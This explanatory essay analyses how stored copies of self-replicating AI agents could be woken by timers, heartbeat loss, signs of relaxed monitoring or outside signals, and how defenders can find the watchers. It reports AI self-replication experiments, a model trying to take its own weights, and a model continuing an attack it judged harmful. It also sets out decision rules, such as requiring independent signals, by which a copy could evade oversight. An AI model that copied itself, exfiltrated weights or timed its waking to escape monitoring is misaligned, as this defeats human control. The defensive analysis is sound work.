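# What could wake a dormant copy of an AI agent: timers, lost contact, relaxed monitoring and outside signals

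## What a dormant copy is and what must keep running for it to wake

A dormant copy of an AI agent is stored but not running, and something could start it later. Dormant copies are part of a wider worry about agents that copy themselves without permission. People who shut down every running copy may leave stored ones behind, and these may start again when some condition is met. Nobody has documented a dormant population of AI copies, so the evidence on what could wake one comes from ordinary malware, incidents and experiments with running agents, and hidden rules that researchers have planted in language models.

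An agent is a language model together with the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the loop as three repeating steps: the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools it has, and observes the outcome. The model itself consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training, which a computer can store as a file. The software around it is the harness. It turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back in, and holds the agent's instructions, memory and credentials. (Reid and colleagues use a separate word, scaffold, for add-ons such as tools and memory. Many writers call all of it the harness.)

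All of this is software, so an agent with enough access can copy it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts self-replication as successful only if the agent deploys a complete, working replica, with weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. Such a replica, once running, is an active copy. By the same definition, a dormant copy is an unfinished replication, because its parts have reached the new machine but nothing has started them.

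Suppose an agent has copied itself, without permission, to four machines. Copy A is running. Copies B, C and D are sets of files on the other three, each containing the weights, the harness and a note of what to do on waking. A copy's trigger is the condition that leads to it starting.

### Why a stored copy cannot wake itself

While it is dormant, copy B cannot check the date, notice that A has gone silent or read a web page. Its weights compute nothing until a program loads them into a processor's memory and gives them an input, and the instructions and notes stored beside them are just text. So a separate small program or service, the watcher, has to keep running while B is dormant to check whether the trigger has been met.

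*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) makes the same distinction in a study of attacks that plant text in always-on agents and take effect later. It separates passive file contents, which matter only when another process reads them, from a scheduled entry, which fires without the agent. In one attack route, an email first persists as a note in the agent's memory. The note later becomes an entry in the machine's task scheduler, which supplies the trigger from then on.

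A watcher can be something simple that already exists, such as an operating system's built-in scheduler or a cloud provider's timing service. It can also be the still-running copy A or a person. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example from a test in which a self-spreading agent was released on an isolated network. The researchers kept the agent contained with a watchdog, a program that automatically restored the network's isolation settings whenever something disrupted them. Guarding a live test is simpler than waking a stored copy after months, but the structure is the same, with a small process that keeps running, checks a condition and acts when the condition is met.

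The watcher also needs a way to reach the copy. If it runs on B's machine, a single command is enough. If it runs on A's machine, it needs B's network address and a credential that B's machine still accepts, and B's machine must be switched on. This remote access tends to fail over time even if nobody attacks it, because administrators change passwords, reassign addresses and retire servers.

A dormant copy also needs hardware that can run its model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 119 gigabytes of weights running on two H100s, data-centre processors (GPUs) with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Smaller models in the same experiments ran on one GPU. Many computers can store a 119-gigabyte file, but far fewer can run the model, so a good hiding place often lacks the hardware to start the copy. Guan and colleagues'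 agent got round this by splitting itself. Copies on machines without a GPU held only the harness and relied on a model on another infected machine for their reasoning. A dormant copy built that way could wake on a machine without a GPU, but only if it could still reach a running model server.

How complex the watcher must be depends on the trigger. Comparing today's date with a stored one takes almost no computation. Judging whether a company has relaxed its monitoring takes reading and inference, and a program that can do this well is close to being an active copy itself, with the use of computing resources and risk of detection that dormancy was supposed to avoid.

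### From condition to action

Four kinds of trigger seem plausible. A timer starts the copy on a set date or after a set delay. A dead-man switch starts it when a heartbeat, a regular message showing that the sender is still running, stops arriving. A watcher may start the copy when it detects signs that people are monitoring AI agents less closely, or when it receives a signal from another agent or a human accomplice.

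Whatever the trigger, the same five links connect the condition to the damage.

| Link | In the example | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A date arrives, or copy A goes silent | None of the watcher's making |
| Observation | The watcher reads a clock or contacts a server | A process that keeps running or recurs; repeated requests to one address |
| Decision | The watcher compares what it read with its rule | The rule itself, in a script or settings file; sometimes a log entry |
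| Start-up | The watcher launches B, which loads its weights | A new model-server process, heavy disk reading, a jump in GPU use |
| Action | B uses its tools and credentials | Logins, network traffic, changed files, perhaps further copies |

Most of the traces appear before or after the wait. Copying B to its machine produces one large transfer, possibly months before anyone has reason to look, and the network logs may be gone by then. Starting up and acting leave many traces, but only once the wait is over. During the wait, a defender can find only the watcher and a very large file that nobody uses. A timer that reads the local clock sends nothing over the network, but a watcher that depends on outside news has to keep checking for it over the network.

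Finding the watcher is more useful than finding one stored copy, because an investigator can read the watcher's rule if it is written in ordinary code. The rule may reveal what the copy was waiting for and where it would have looked for instructions. It also shows how the watcher could start a copy when the condition isn't met, or fail to start one when it is. An investigator can't read a backdoor's rule in the same way, because it is hidden in the model's own weights.

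Activity at the noisy end of the table is harder to detect than it looks there. Air and colleagues list the signals a self-replicating agent gives off: large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new model-server processes and network scanning. But they note that large model transfers and GPU servers are routine wherever people do machine learning. Their agents also used several transfer methods and set up each replica differently, so no single signature would have caught them all. A replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas organisations took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 figure they cite from the security firm Mandiant. If start-up goes unnoticed for nearly that long, a woken copy has time to make others.

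### Why an agent might leave copies dormant

The two-GPU model costs $5 to $8 an hour to run at the cloud prices Air and colleagues give, so keeping B, C and D all running would cost roughly $11,000 to $17,000 a month. Storing three sets of weights on disk costs a small fraction of that. An agent on stolen machines doesn't pay for them, but their owner may notice a busy GPU, and a defender can log every request an active copy sends.

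Dormancy also protects a copy from routine cleanup. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test environment in which an automated process periodically scales down running services to reclaim resources. Such a process would end copy A but would not normally touch a dormant copy stored as a file on a disk.

But a stored copy makes no progress on whatever goal the agent had. It cannot notice an investigation and move, so it is lost if an administrator wipes the disk or lets the server lease lapse. Its credentials expire while it waits. It also falls behind newer models. In Air and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working replica in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%. A copy dormant for those nine months would wake with the older model's abilities and face defenders equipped with the newer one.

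An agent that wanted to survive a clean-up could also just keep more copies running. Guan and colleagues designed their worm this way. When some infected machines go down, the surviving copies take over their work and can reinfect machines that people have cleaned. Their test network had no active defences, though, and running extra copies is an easy safeguard only where nobody is looking for them. Dormancy becomes more useful to an agent as monitoring improves, so the organisations most likely to catch active copies also have the most reason to search for stored ones.

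### How real the threat is

The best evidence that agents can produce copies comes from two experiments published in 2026. Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, placed an agent on one machine and a deliberately vulnerable web application on another. They prompted the agent to break into the second machine and install a working copy of a model and harness there. They counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered requests. The Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models run only on their developers' servers and could not transfer their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

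| Model | Working replicas, of attempts not refused | Rate | Rate with refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

The last column matters for estimating risk because the larger Qwen model refused 77 of its 124 attempts. However, Air and colleagues found the refusals inconsistent and note that further training can remove them from a model with public weights.

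In a separate run, the smaller Qwen model started from a single prompt and copied itself from one rented machine to the next across three continents. It completed three hops in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped it.

Part of the Palisade work comes close to dormancy. After a successful replication, the researchers saved a snapshot of the new machine's disk, then later loaded it and set the stored copy to attack a fresh target. The restarted copies of the larger Qwen model produced working replicas of their own in 9% of attempts at the second hop and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. So a stored copy can still act when it is restarted. But the researchers' own software served as the watcher, the route and the supplier of hardware, all of which an unauthorised copy would have to arrange for itself.

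Guan and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, tested how an agent spreads across a network rather than how it makes a single copy. In each of 15 seven-day runs, they released their agent on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. Copies reached an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8% of the network. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had active defensive software. To save GPUs, the main runs used a shared model server. In a separate test, the agent also had to set up its own model server on the new machine, and it succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

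Both experiments tested whether agents are able to copy themselves. The Palisade agents did so because a prompt told them to, and the Toronto agent did so because its designers had built it as a worm. The evidence on whether agents are inclined to copy themselves is thinner and mixed. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although its measure of the ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus, trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials.

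Several security specialists think the Palisade result adds little. In remarks to The Guardian, reported in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly said malware has copied itself for decades, though he knew of nobody who had done this in the wild with a locally run language model. He compared the test systems to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring, where sending 100 gigabytes to every newly hacked machine would stand out. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that the mechanism is familiar from malware and that the largest models need too much hardware to spread this way. In the same article, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School thought the speed of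 improvement was new.

O'Reilly's point about noise applies well to an ordinary office network. It is weaker inside an AI company or a cloud region full of GPUs, where such transfers happen all day. Those are also the places with hardware that could run the copy. Dormancy weakens the point further, since each stored copy needs only one transfer.

The closest real incident on record involved running agents, not stored copies. According to Senate testimony reported by Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, about 1,200 agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviewed the related problem of dormant destructive rules hidden in agents and found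 no documented case in an official model or agent product.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of agents that operates on its own when no human knows about it or has allowed it. METR considers it plausible that the companies' own agents could have started a very small one and had some reason to try. It also concludes that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or made one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR found the agents markedly weaker at stealth and at modelling adversaries than at engineering, and an agent would need both of those weaker skills to set up a trigger that outlasts a search by defenders.

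That is moderately reassuring about the example, with two reservations. First, METR's definition covers agents that are running, so copies B, C and D would fall outside it until they woke, and four copies may be too few to count as a large deployment anyway. Second, the judgement is getting old, since it describes agents as of February and March 2026. METR warned that the risk "could increase rapidly" (quoted by Vermes in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*). In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they track had kept climbing and were getting harder to measure.

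## The errors a wake-up condition can make

A wake-up condition can cause two kinds of error. A false awakening starts the dormant copy when waking is unsafe for it, and a missed awakening leaves it dormant when waking is safe. Waking is safe for the copy if nobody would notice it running in time to stop it. The watcher cannot observe this directly, so it checks a stand-in, such as a date, a silence or a change on a web page. Both errors can therefore occur even when the watcher works correctly. For example, it can read its clock correctly and start copy B on a machine that investigators are already monitoring.

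A false awakening can harm the agent more than a missed one, after which the watcher can usually try again the next day. If the copy wakes at the wrong time, the agent can lose it and, once investigators read its files, the other copies too.

### How sure the watcher must be

Suppose a copy gains G by waking safely and loses L by waking under observation, both measured against staying dormant for now. If p is the probability that conditions are safe, given that the signal has appeared, then the average result of waking is pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(G + L).

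If G and L are equal, the threshold is 50%. If L is four times G, it is 80%. If an administrator is going to wipe B's disk next week, B loses little by waking today, so L shrinks. If L falls to a quarter of G, the threshold is 20%. A copy that could wait safely for years has more to lose, so L is larger and the copy needs better evidence.

Suppose that conditions are safe 5% of the time, that the signal appears in 90% of safe cases and 10% of unsafe ones, and that L is four times G. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured them for a real dormant copy. Out of 10,000 cases, 500 are safe, and the signal appears in 450 of them. It also appears in 950 of the 9,500 unsafe cases. A watcher that fired on this signal would therefore be right in only 450 of 1,400 cases, or 32%, which is well below the 80% threshold.

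People tend to find this surprising because the signal looks accurate. Axelsson worked through the same problem from the defender's side in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). His example is a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, of which about 20 come from real intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, only about two thirds of its alarms are genuine at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 records, and about 2% are genuine at 1 in 1,000. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits how useful such a system is.

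The same holds for the watcher. If the signal in the example appeared in every safe case rather than 90% of them, the chance of safety would rise only from 32% to 34%. Halving how often it appears in unsafe cases would instead raise the chance from 32% to 49%.

### Whether a model could judge better

A watcher that is itself a language model could weigh many clues instead of checking one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured a related skill by asking 12 models whether transcripts of conversations and agent sessions came from evaluation or deployment. The models' AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random deployment one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Newer models did better than older ones from the same developer. A yes-or-no test with the error rates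 in the worked example would score 0.90, so the example assumes slightly better discrimination than any of these models showed.

The judgements also depended on an irrelevant cue. Every judge that Li and colleagues compared rated real-use transcripts from one Claude model as more like deployment than those from other models, mostly because of their writing style. A defender who found such a cue could use it to mislead a watcher without changing the monitoring.

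A worse error is possible when a model has a stake in whether the condition is met. It may act on the wrong answer even though it would give the right one if asked. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person who had no part in the test. The model had described the maintainer as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulated environment. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add statements suggesting that it was dealing with a real person on the real internet. With about four such statements, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even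 with 16 statements added.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The result came from a running agent with a task to finish, so it doesn't carry over directly to a watcher. But it suggests that a model inclined to wake its copy might err towards waking, and that its accuracy on neutral questions would then make its false-awakening rate look lower than it is.

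### Requiring two signals, or accepting either

Suppose the watcher looks for two signals, A and B, each with the error rates above. If they are independent, so that seeing one doesn't make the other more likely, both appear in 81% of safe cases and 1% of unsafe ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases, 500 of them safe. The last column counts each safe start as a gain of G and each false awakening as a loss of 4G.

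| Rule for waking | Safe starts | False awakenings | Missed awakenings | Chance of safety on waking | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 450 | 950 | 50 | 32% | −3,350 G |
| A and B | 405 | 95 | 95 | 81% | +25 G |
| A or B | 495 | 1,805 | 5 | 22% | −6,725 G |
| A and B, where a defender fakes B whenever A appears in an unsafe case | 405 | 950 | 95 | 30% | −3,395 G |

Requiring both signals just clears the 80% threshold but nearly doubles the number of missed awakenings. Each additional required signal increases the misses further, and a rule that required ten would miss 65% of its opportunities. A rule that accepts either signal misses almost no opportunities, but nearly four in five of its awakenings are false.

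All of the gain from the "and" rule comes from the signals being independent. In the last row, one defender controls both, so the second signal adds no information about danger and the copy ends up slightly worse off than with A alone. In this example, staging both signals together in just one unsafe case in a thousand pushes the chance of safety back below 80%. Such a low rate is enough because the example sits close to its threshold, but a watcher with better signals would still need them to have separate causes. Two web pages run by the same company don't have separate causes, and neither do two readings that reach the watcher through the same network connection.

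### Small error rates over a long wait

A watcher may check its condition hundreds of times before the right moment arrives, and each check is another chance to be wrong. If it checks once a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, the chance of getting through a year without a false awakening is 0.999^365, or about 69%. The chance of at least one false awakening is therefore about 31% within a year, and it passes 50% after about 23 months.

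Hourly checks with the same error rate would make a false awakening within the year almost certain. Keeping the yearly risk to 1% with daily checks would require a false alarm rate of no more than about one in 36,000 checks, which is close to the rate Axelsson thought intrusion detectors might never reach.

If B, C and D each have their own watcher with a 0.1% daily error rate, the chance that at least one of them wakes falsely within a year is 67%. Sharing one watcher would lower that to 31%, but a single error would start all three.

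This calculation assumes that each check is independent, but errors often come in runs, because a watcher that misreads a page will keep misreading it until somebody changes the page. Such a watcher has fewer separate chances to fail than it has checks, so its yearly risk is lower for the same average error rate. Heartbeat checks are also prone to repeated errors.

### When waking at random is better than sensing

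Sensing uses computing resources and may reveal the watcher. A copy could instead wake at random times, with a watcher that only makes random draws.

Biologists have studied this choice in microbes. In a 2005 model by Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler, genetically identical cells live in an environment that occasionally changes. Each cell can take several forms, and a different form grows fastest in each environment. Sensing cells detect a change and switch to the form that grows fastest there, while random switchers change form at fixed rates regardless of the environment.

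Kussell and Leibler compared the two by long-term growth rate, the average rate at which the logarithm of the population's size rises. They used the logarithm because populations grow by multiplication, so one disastrous period can undo many good ones. Both kinds of population lose some growth after each change, while the cells best suited to the new environment take over. The sensing population also loses growth by constantly maintaining its sensors, and the random population loses growth because some of its cells are always in the wrong form. The random population does best when its switching rates match the environment's statistics, so that cells rarely switch into forms suited to rare conditions.

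In the simplest case, where all environments last equally long on average and every wrong form grows equally slowly, sensing wins only if its cost c satisfies

c < (1/τ) × [1 + ln(Δτ/2) − ln(1 + Δ/H) + I]

Here τ is the average time between changes, Δ is how much faster the right form grows than a wrong one, H is the rate at which sensing cells switch, and I measures how unpredictable the next environment is. Fast switching and an unpredictable environment both make a sensor worth more. But the result shrinks as τ rises, because the division by τ outweighs the slow growth of the bracket.

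Suppose two environments alternate, sensors respond at once, and Δ is 1 per day. If the environment changes every 10 days, a sensor is worth having if it reduces the growth rate by less than 0.26 per day. The limit falls to 0.05 if the change comes every 100 days, and to 0.007 if it comes every 1,000 days. A sensor slows growth every day but helps only when the environment changes, so random switching does better when changes are rare.

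Theorists disagree about which conditions favour responding to cues and which favour switching at random. *From dividing to dormant*, a review of inactive microbes, describes a theory in which stable habitats favour responses to cues and unstable ones favour randomness. The review agrees that random switching needs little or no investment in sensing.

Signals may also be unreliable, as a watcher's would be. Arnoldini, Mostowy and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals*, modelled cells that can enter a protected state before a period of stress. Reliable warnings favoured cells that respond to them, unreliable ones favoured mostly random switching, and moderately reliable ones favoured a mixture. As the warnings became less reliable, the best strategy switched cells to the protected state needlessly in 28% of time steps instead of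 11%, but left them unprotected under stress, the worse error, in only about 2% throughout. For a dormant copy, the worse error is waking at the wrong time, so a similar strategy would mean sleeping through many good opportunities.

Random waking looks much worse under the waking rule. It uses no signal, so p stays at 5%, the share of the time when conditions are safe. Waking is then worthwhile only if L is less than a nineteenth of G. A loss that small may be realistic for a bacterium in a population of millions, where one survivor can found a new colony. In the worked example, where L is four times G, each random awakening would lose 3.75 G on average.

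### A virus that responds to damage and bacteria that wake at random

Phage lambda, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*, shows how a sensing trigger can go wrong. It can insert its DNA into the bacterium's chromosome and stay there as a prophage, which the host copies along with its own genes. A repressor protein keeps the viral genes switched off. When the host's DNA is damaged, the host protein RecA makes the repressor cut itself, and the virus multiplies and bursts the cell.

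Lambda wakes by mistake in about one in 100,000 cells per generation. According to *Epigenetics as a first exit problem*, most of these errors come from random firing of the damage alarm. The repressor switch itself fails less than once in 10 million cells per generation, which makes it at least a hundred times more reliable than the alarm. *Stability and gene strand bias of lambda prophages and chromosome organization* supports this, finding that lambda prophages release far fewer viruses in bacteria without a working RecA, which the alarm needs. For prophages more widely, the review *SOS-independent prophage induction pathways and their contributions to antibiotic resistance gene dissemination* gives a typical range from one in a million to one in a hundred, and attributes spontaneous waking mainly to chance fluctuations in the repressor.

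Outsiders can also wake the dormant virus lambda, because its trigger responds to DNA damage from any cause. Some gut bacteria make colibactin, a toxin that damages DNA. In *The bacterial toxin colibactin triggers prophage induction*, Silpe, Wong and colleagues (2022) grew toxin-producing bacteria together with bacteria carrying lambda. After 24 hours, they found orders of magnitude more virus than when the lambda carriers grew with harmless neighbours.

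An outsider can also cause missed awakenings. Phi3T, a virus of another bacterium, also responds to a small molecule that builds up when most nearby hosts are already infected and waking would gain little. When Bruce, Lion and colleagues (2021) added a synthetic version of the molecule, far fewer dormant viruses woke (*Regulation of prophage induction and lysogenization by phage communication systems*).

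Persisters, bacteria that survive an antibiotic because they are dormant when it arrives, are an example of random waking. Windels, Ben Meriem and colleagues (2019), in *Enrichment of persisters enabled by a ß-lactam-induced filamentation method*, isolated *E. coli* persisters, put them in fresh nutrients and timed how long several hundred individual cells took to divide. Some divided within minutes and others only after 13 hours, a pattern that fits a constant chance of waking at any moment. In a separate test with the antibiotic still present, the persisters slowly died off, which Windels and colleagues attribute to cells waking before the drug was gone. However, the review *Molecular Basis of Persister Awakening and Lag-Phase Recovery in Escherichia coli* reports that waking time also depends on how deeply a cell is dormant and how much damage it carries, so the timing is not purely random.

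The comparison with software fails in several places. Lambda wakes in response to danger, not safety; *Bacteriophage 434 Hex Protein Prevents RecA-Mediated Repressor Autocleavage* describes waking as an escape from hosts "whose survival is in doubt". In the waking rule, damage to the host lowers L because it makes staying dormant nearly worthless. A bacterium also carries its own machinery for waking, while a stored copy of an agent needs a separate watcher even to wake at random.

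The largest difference is in how losses spread. Some biologists propose a "scout" model, described in *Rapid and efficient labeling by a selective organic fluorophore probe*, in which a single cell occasionally wakes at random and tests the surroundings while the rest stay dormant. If a scout dies, the population loses one cell, and the death doesn't expose the others. An agent's scout could leave investigators with its files, its credentials and perhaps the addresses of the other copies. With only B, C and D in reserve, there are also too few copies for good and bad luck to average out. Defenders can also study a watcher's rule and arrange conditions to suit themselves, which antibiotics can't do with persisters.

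### What defenders can change

A signal's value to a watcher depends on how much more often it appears in safe conditions than in unsafe ones. Defenders can therefore make a signal less useful by causing it to appear in unsafe conditions too, for example by planting decoy signs of relaxed monitoring. They don't need to suppress the signal or know where any copy is. If the signal in the worked example appeared in 50% of unsafe cases instead of 10%, the chance of safety given the signal would fall from 32% to 9%. If it appeared in 90% of unsafe cases, that chance would fall to 5%, the same as with no signal.

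How much the defenders gain depends on whether the watcher can revise its rule. If it can, it would stop acting on the signal, and the copy would stay dormant, harmless for the moment but still on the disk. A simple watcher with a fixed rule would keep waking the copy. In the worked example, its false awakenings would rise from 950 to 4,750 in 10,000 cases, and each would give defenders a running copy that they are in a position to catch.

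Medicine has a close parallel in "wake-up therapy". *The Pharmacology of Bacterial Persistence*, a review, describes it as an emerging strategy of deliberately waking persister bacteria so that ordinary antibiotics can kill them. The antibiotic must be present when the cells wake. Similarly, defenders who send a false signal to wake dormant copies must be monitoring every machine that receives it. The signal may also reach a copy on an unmonitored machine, where conditions really are safe for the copy, and the defenders will then have started it themselves.

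## Timers

A timer is the simplest of the four triggers. Malware authors have used timers for more than twenty years, which has left a long record of how timers behave and how defenders find them.

### Three forms

A trigger set for a fixed date needs only a clock that shows the right day and a program that checks it, and the date can be years away. In 2023 and 2024, someone using the name shanhai666 published nine malicious packages on NuGet, a public library of reusable code for Microsoft's .NET software. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) reports that one was due to activate on 8 August 2027 and several others on 29 November 2028. Once a package activated, every database query would have a one-in-five chance of crashing the program that made it. Developers had downloaded the nine packages 9,488 times before the security firm Socket reported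 them in November 2025. NuGet has since removed them, according to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*. But removal from the library doesn't delete them from programs that already include them, and neither date has arrived.

A delay after installation also needs a record of when the wait began. SUNBURST, the remote-access code that attackers hid in SolarWinds' Orion network software in 2020, used the date on its own file. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020) found in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* that it ran only once the file had reached a randomly chosen age of between 12 and 14 days. Before then, it checked again each time one of Orion's background tasks called it. Global Security Mag's *Kaspersky shares initial analysis into the Sunburst malware* reports that more than 18,000 customers downloaded the code and that the wait made it hard to catch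 in a sandbox, an isolated machine for testing suspicious software. SUNBURST went undetected for seven months, which Eckels and colleagues attribute partly to the delay and the code's other checks.

A random interval makes it harder to predict when a copy will wake. In the 2023 attack on users of 3CX's phone software, the malware picked a random date one to four weeks ahead and slept until then, according to Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, a security firm. A watcher could instead draw at random every day. With a 1% chance of waking each day, a copy would wait 100 days on average, but half would wake within 69 days and one in 20 would still be dormant after 298.

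The choice matters most when there are several copies:

| Form | What the watcher needs | When copies B, C and D wake |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The right date | All on the same day |
| Delay after installation | A clock and a record of when the wait began | As far apart as their installation dates |
| Random interval, 1% chance a day | A daily check and a random number | The first after about 34 days on average, the last after about 183 |

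If all three copies wake on the same day, defenders who find one have no time to look for the others before they wake. Drawing the wake dates at random spreads them out. In the last row, defenders who caught the first copy as it woke would have about five months, on average, before the last one woke.

### Quiet but blind

A timer that uses the local clock needs no network traffic. If the operating system's scheduler does the waiting, the watcher's only trace is an entry in a list of jobs. Other triggers can leave so little evidence only if the watcher is on the same machine as whatever it observes.

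A timer fires regardless of conditions, so in the worked example it has only a 5% chance of waking the copy safely, the same as random waking.

Whoever sets the timer can improve these odds a little by choosing the date well. *JavaSith* (Cohen, 2025) notes that attackers released a malicious update to the Cyberhaven browser extension in December 2024, during a holiday period when few people were watching. The attackers chose only a release date, but a timer could be set for the same sort of period. An attacker may also guess how long an investigation will last. After one victim began responding to an intrusion, the attackers installed a sample of BRICKSTORM, a remote-access program, that was set to contact its operators only after a date months ahead. They probably hoped the investigation would be over by then, but Mandiant recovered the sample.

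SUNBURST didn't rely on its timer alone. After the delay, the code also checked that the machine belonged to an organisation's network and that none of a long list of analysis tools was running. This is the "and" rule from the worked example, with the timer as one of several conditions. The other conditions partly make up for the timer's inability to detect anything about its surroundings.

Defenders who find a timer early enough can also learn when it will go off and prepare. The Sober.X worm counted the days since 29 October 2005 and was due to download new instructions when the count reached 68 and 69, on 5 and 6 January 2006. According to *Temporal Search* (Crandall, Wassermann and colleagues, 2006), antivirus analysts worked out the dates and web addresses months ahead and warned the companies that ran the web servers. The companies then blocked registration of those addresses.

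### Ordinary agents also wake on schedules

Many people now use timers to start AI agents. A user may ask an agent to write a report every Monday or check an inbox every half hour, and the agent product stores the request as a scheduled task. Always-on agents may also have periodic check-ins, in which the harness starts the model, gives it a list of standing instructions and lets it decide whether anything needs doing. Some frameworks call these check-ins heartbeats, although they are timers, not signals to others that the agent is still running.

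A job that starts a language model at three in the morning with nobody present may be normal, and so may the burst of GPU use that follows. An agent may have created the job itself at a user's request. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* describes an attack that exploits this ability to schedule jobs, in which text from an email ends up as an entry in the task scheduler.

Defenders can still look for differences between a timer for copy B and a legitimate job. A legitimate job usually has an owner who can explain it, runs often and calls a model the organisation knows about. A timer for copy B would have to start a model from unregistered weights, and it might sit in the scheduler for months without running.

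Standing instructions cause another problem because they are written in ordinary language. If an agent's task list includes an instruction to run a certain file on 1 March, the model checks the date when it reads the list, and no code makes that comparison. Defenders therefore need to search agents' memories and task lists as well as their code.

### Listing scheduled jobs

The easiest defence is to list every scheduled job. Jobs may be stored in each machine's operating system, a cloud provider's timing service, the tools that build and release software, or an agent product's own task list. For each job, defenders need to know who created it and when, what it starts, and when it will next run. The jobs to check first are those with no known owner and those that have never run but are due in several months.

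MITRE's *Delay Execution* (2025), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, says that preventive controls can't easily stop delays because delays rely on normal system features. It suggests looking for short-lived processes that call sleep functions, especially when a suspicious script started them. That advice suits malware that pauses for minutes better than a job that does nothing for a year.

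Listing scheduled jobs would also have missed SUNBURST and the NuGet packages, because each ran its check inside a program people already used and had no scheduler entry of its own.

### Searching code for dates

Code search can find timers of this kind. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that looks for suspicious conditions in Android apps rather than harmful actions. It works out what each condition compares, such as today's date with a date written into the code. It then checks whether the condition controls a sensitive operation, such as sending data over the network.

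Each filtering step removes many harmless apps. Of 4,950 apps that used time functions, 1,026 contained code that ran only under a time-related condition. The condition was suspiciously narrow in 302 of them, and in 30 of those it also controlled a sensitive operation. Further filters left 10 apps for a person to inspect. Most of the remaining date checks had ordinary purposes, such as ending a trial period or counting down to an event.

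The tool also looked for triggers based on location and text messages. Across all three kinds of trigger, it flagged 35 of 9,313 apps from Google's store (0.38%) and caught all 14 malicious apps in the test. One general-purpose malware detector missed 8 of the 14, and another missed 11. However, the malicious sample was small, and a contractor had written 11 of the 14 apps for a research programme on detecting malicious apps.

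An attempt to replicate the low false-alarm rate mostly failed. Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, couldn't get the original tool, so they rebuilt it from the published description and ran it on 508,122 apps. It flagged 99,651 apps, and they estimated the false-positive rate at more than 17%. About 98% of the flagged conditions involved time. They could get close to the original rate only through drastic changes, such as dropping 90% of the operations the tool treated as sensitive, which would make it miss many real triggers.

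This is the base-rate problem from Axelsson's work on intrusion detection. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 scripts, one of which is the watcher for copy B. A tool with a false-alarm rate of 0.38% would flag about 38 harmless scripts, which someone could read in a day or two. At 17%, it would flag about 1,700 harmless scripts.

Finding a dormant copy should be easier than finding malware in general. Samhi and Bartel had to keep a long list of sensitive operations because an app's timer might trigger almost anything. A program waiting to wake a dormant copy has to start a model, or get something else to start one. Defenders can therefore use a short list of operations, such as launching a model server or reading a very large file, and miss much less than they would if they used a short list for general malware. Even so, the list will produce many false alarms in a company that runs scheduled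 AI jobs all day.

Language models may help read what the search finds. *MalTotal* (2026) uses them to find malicious code in Python and JavaScript packages and reports strong results on packages released after the models' training, though it does not focus on timers.

### Moving the clock forward

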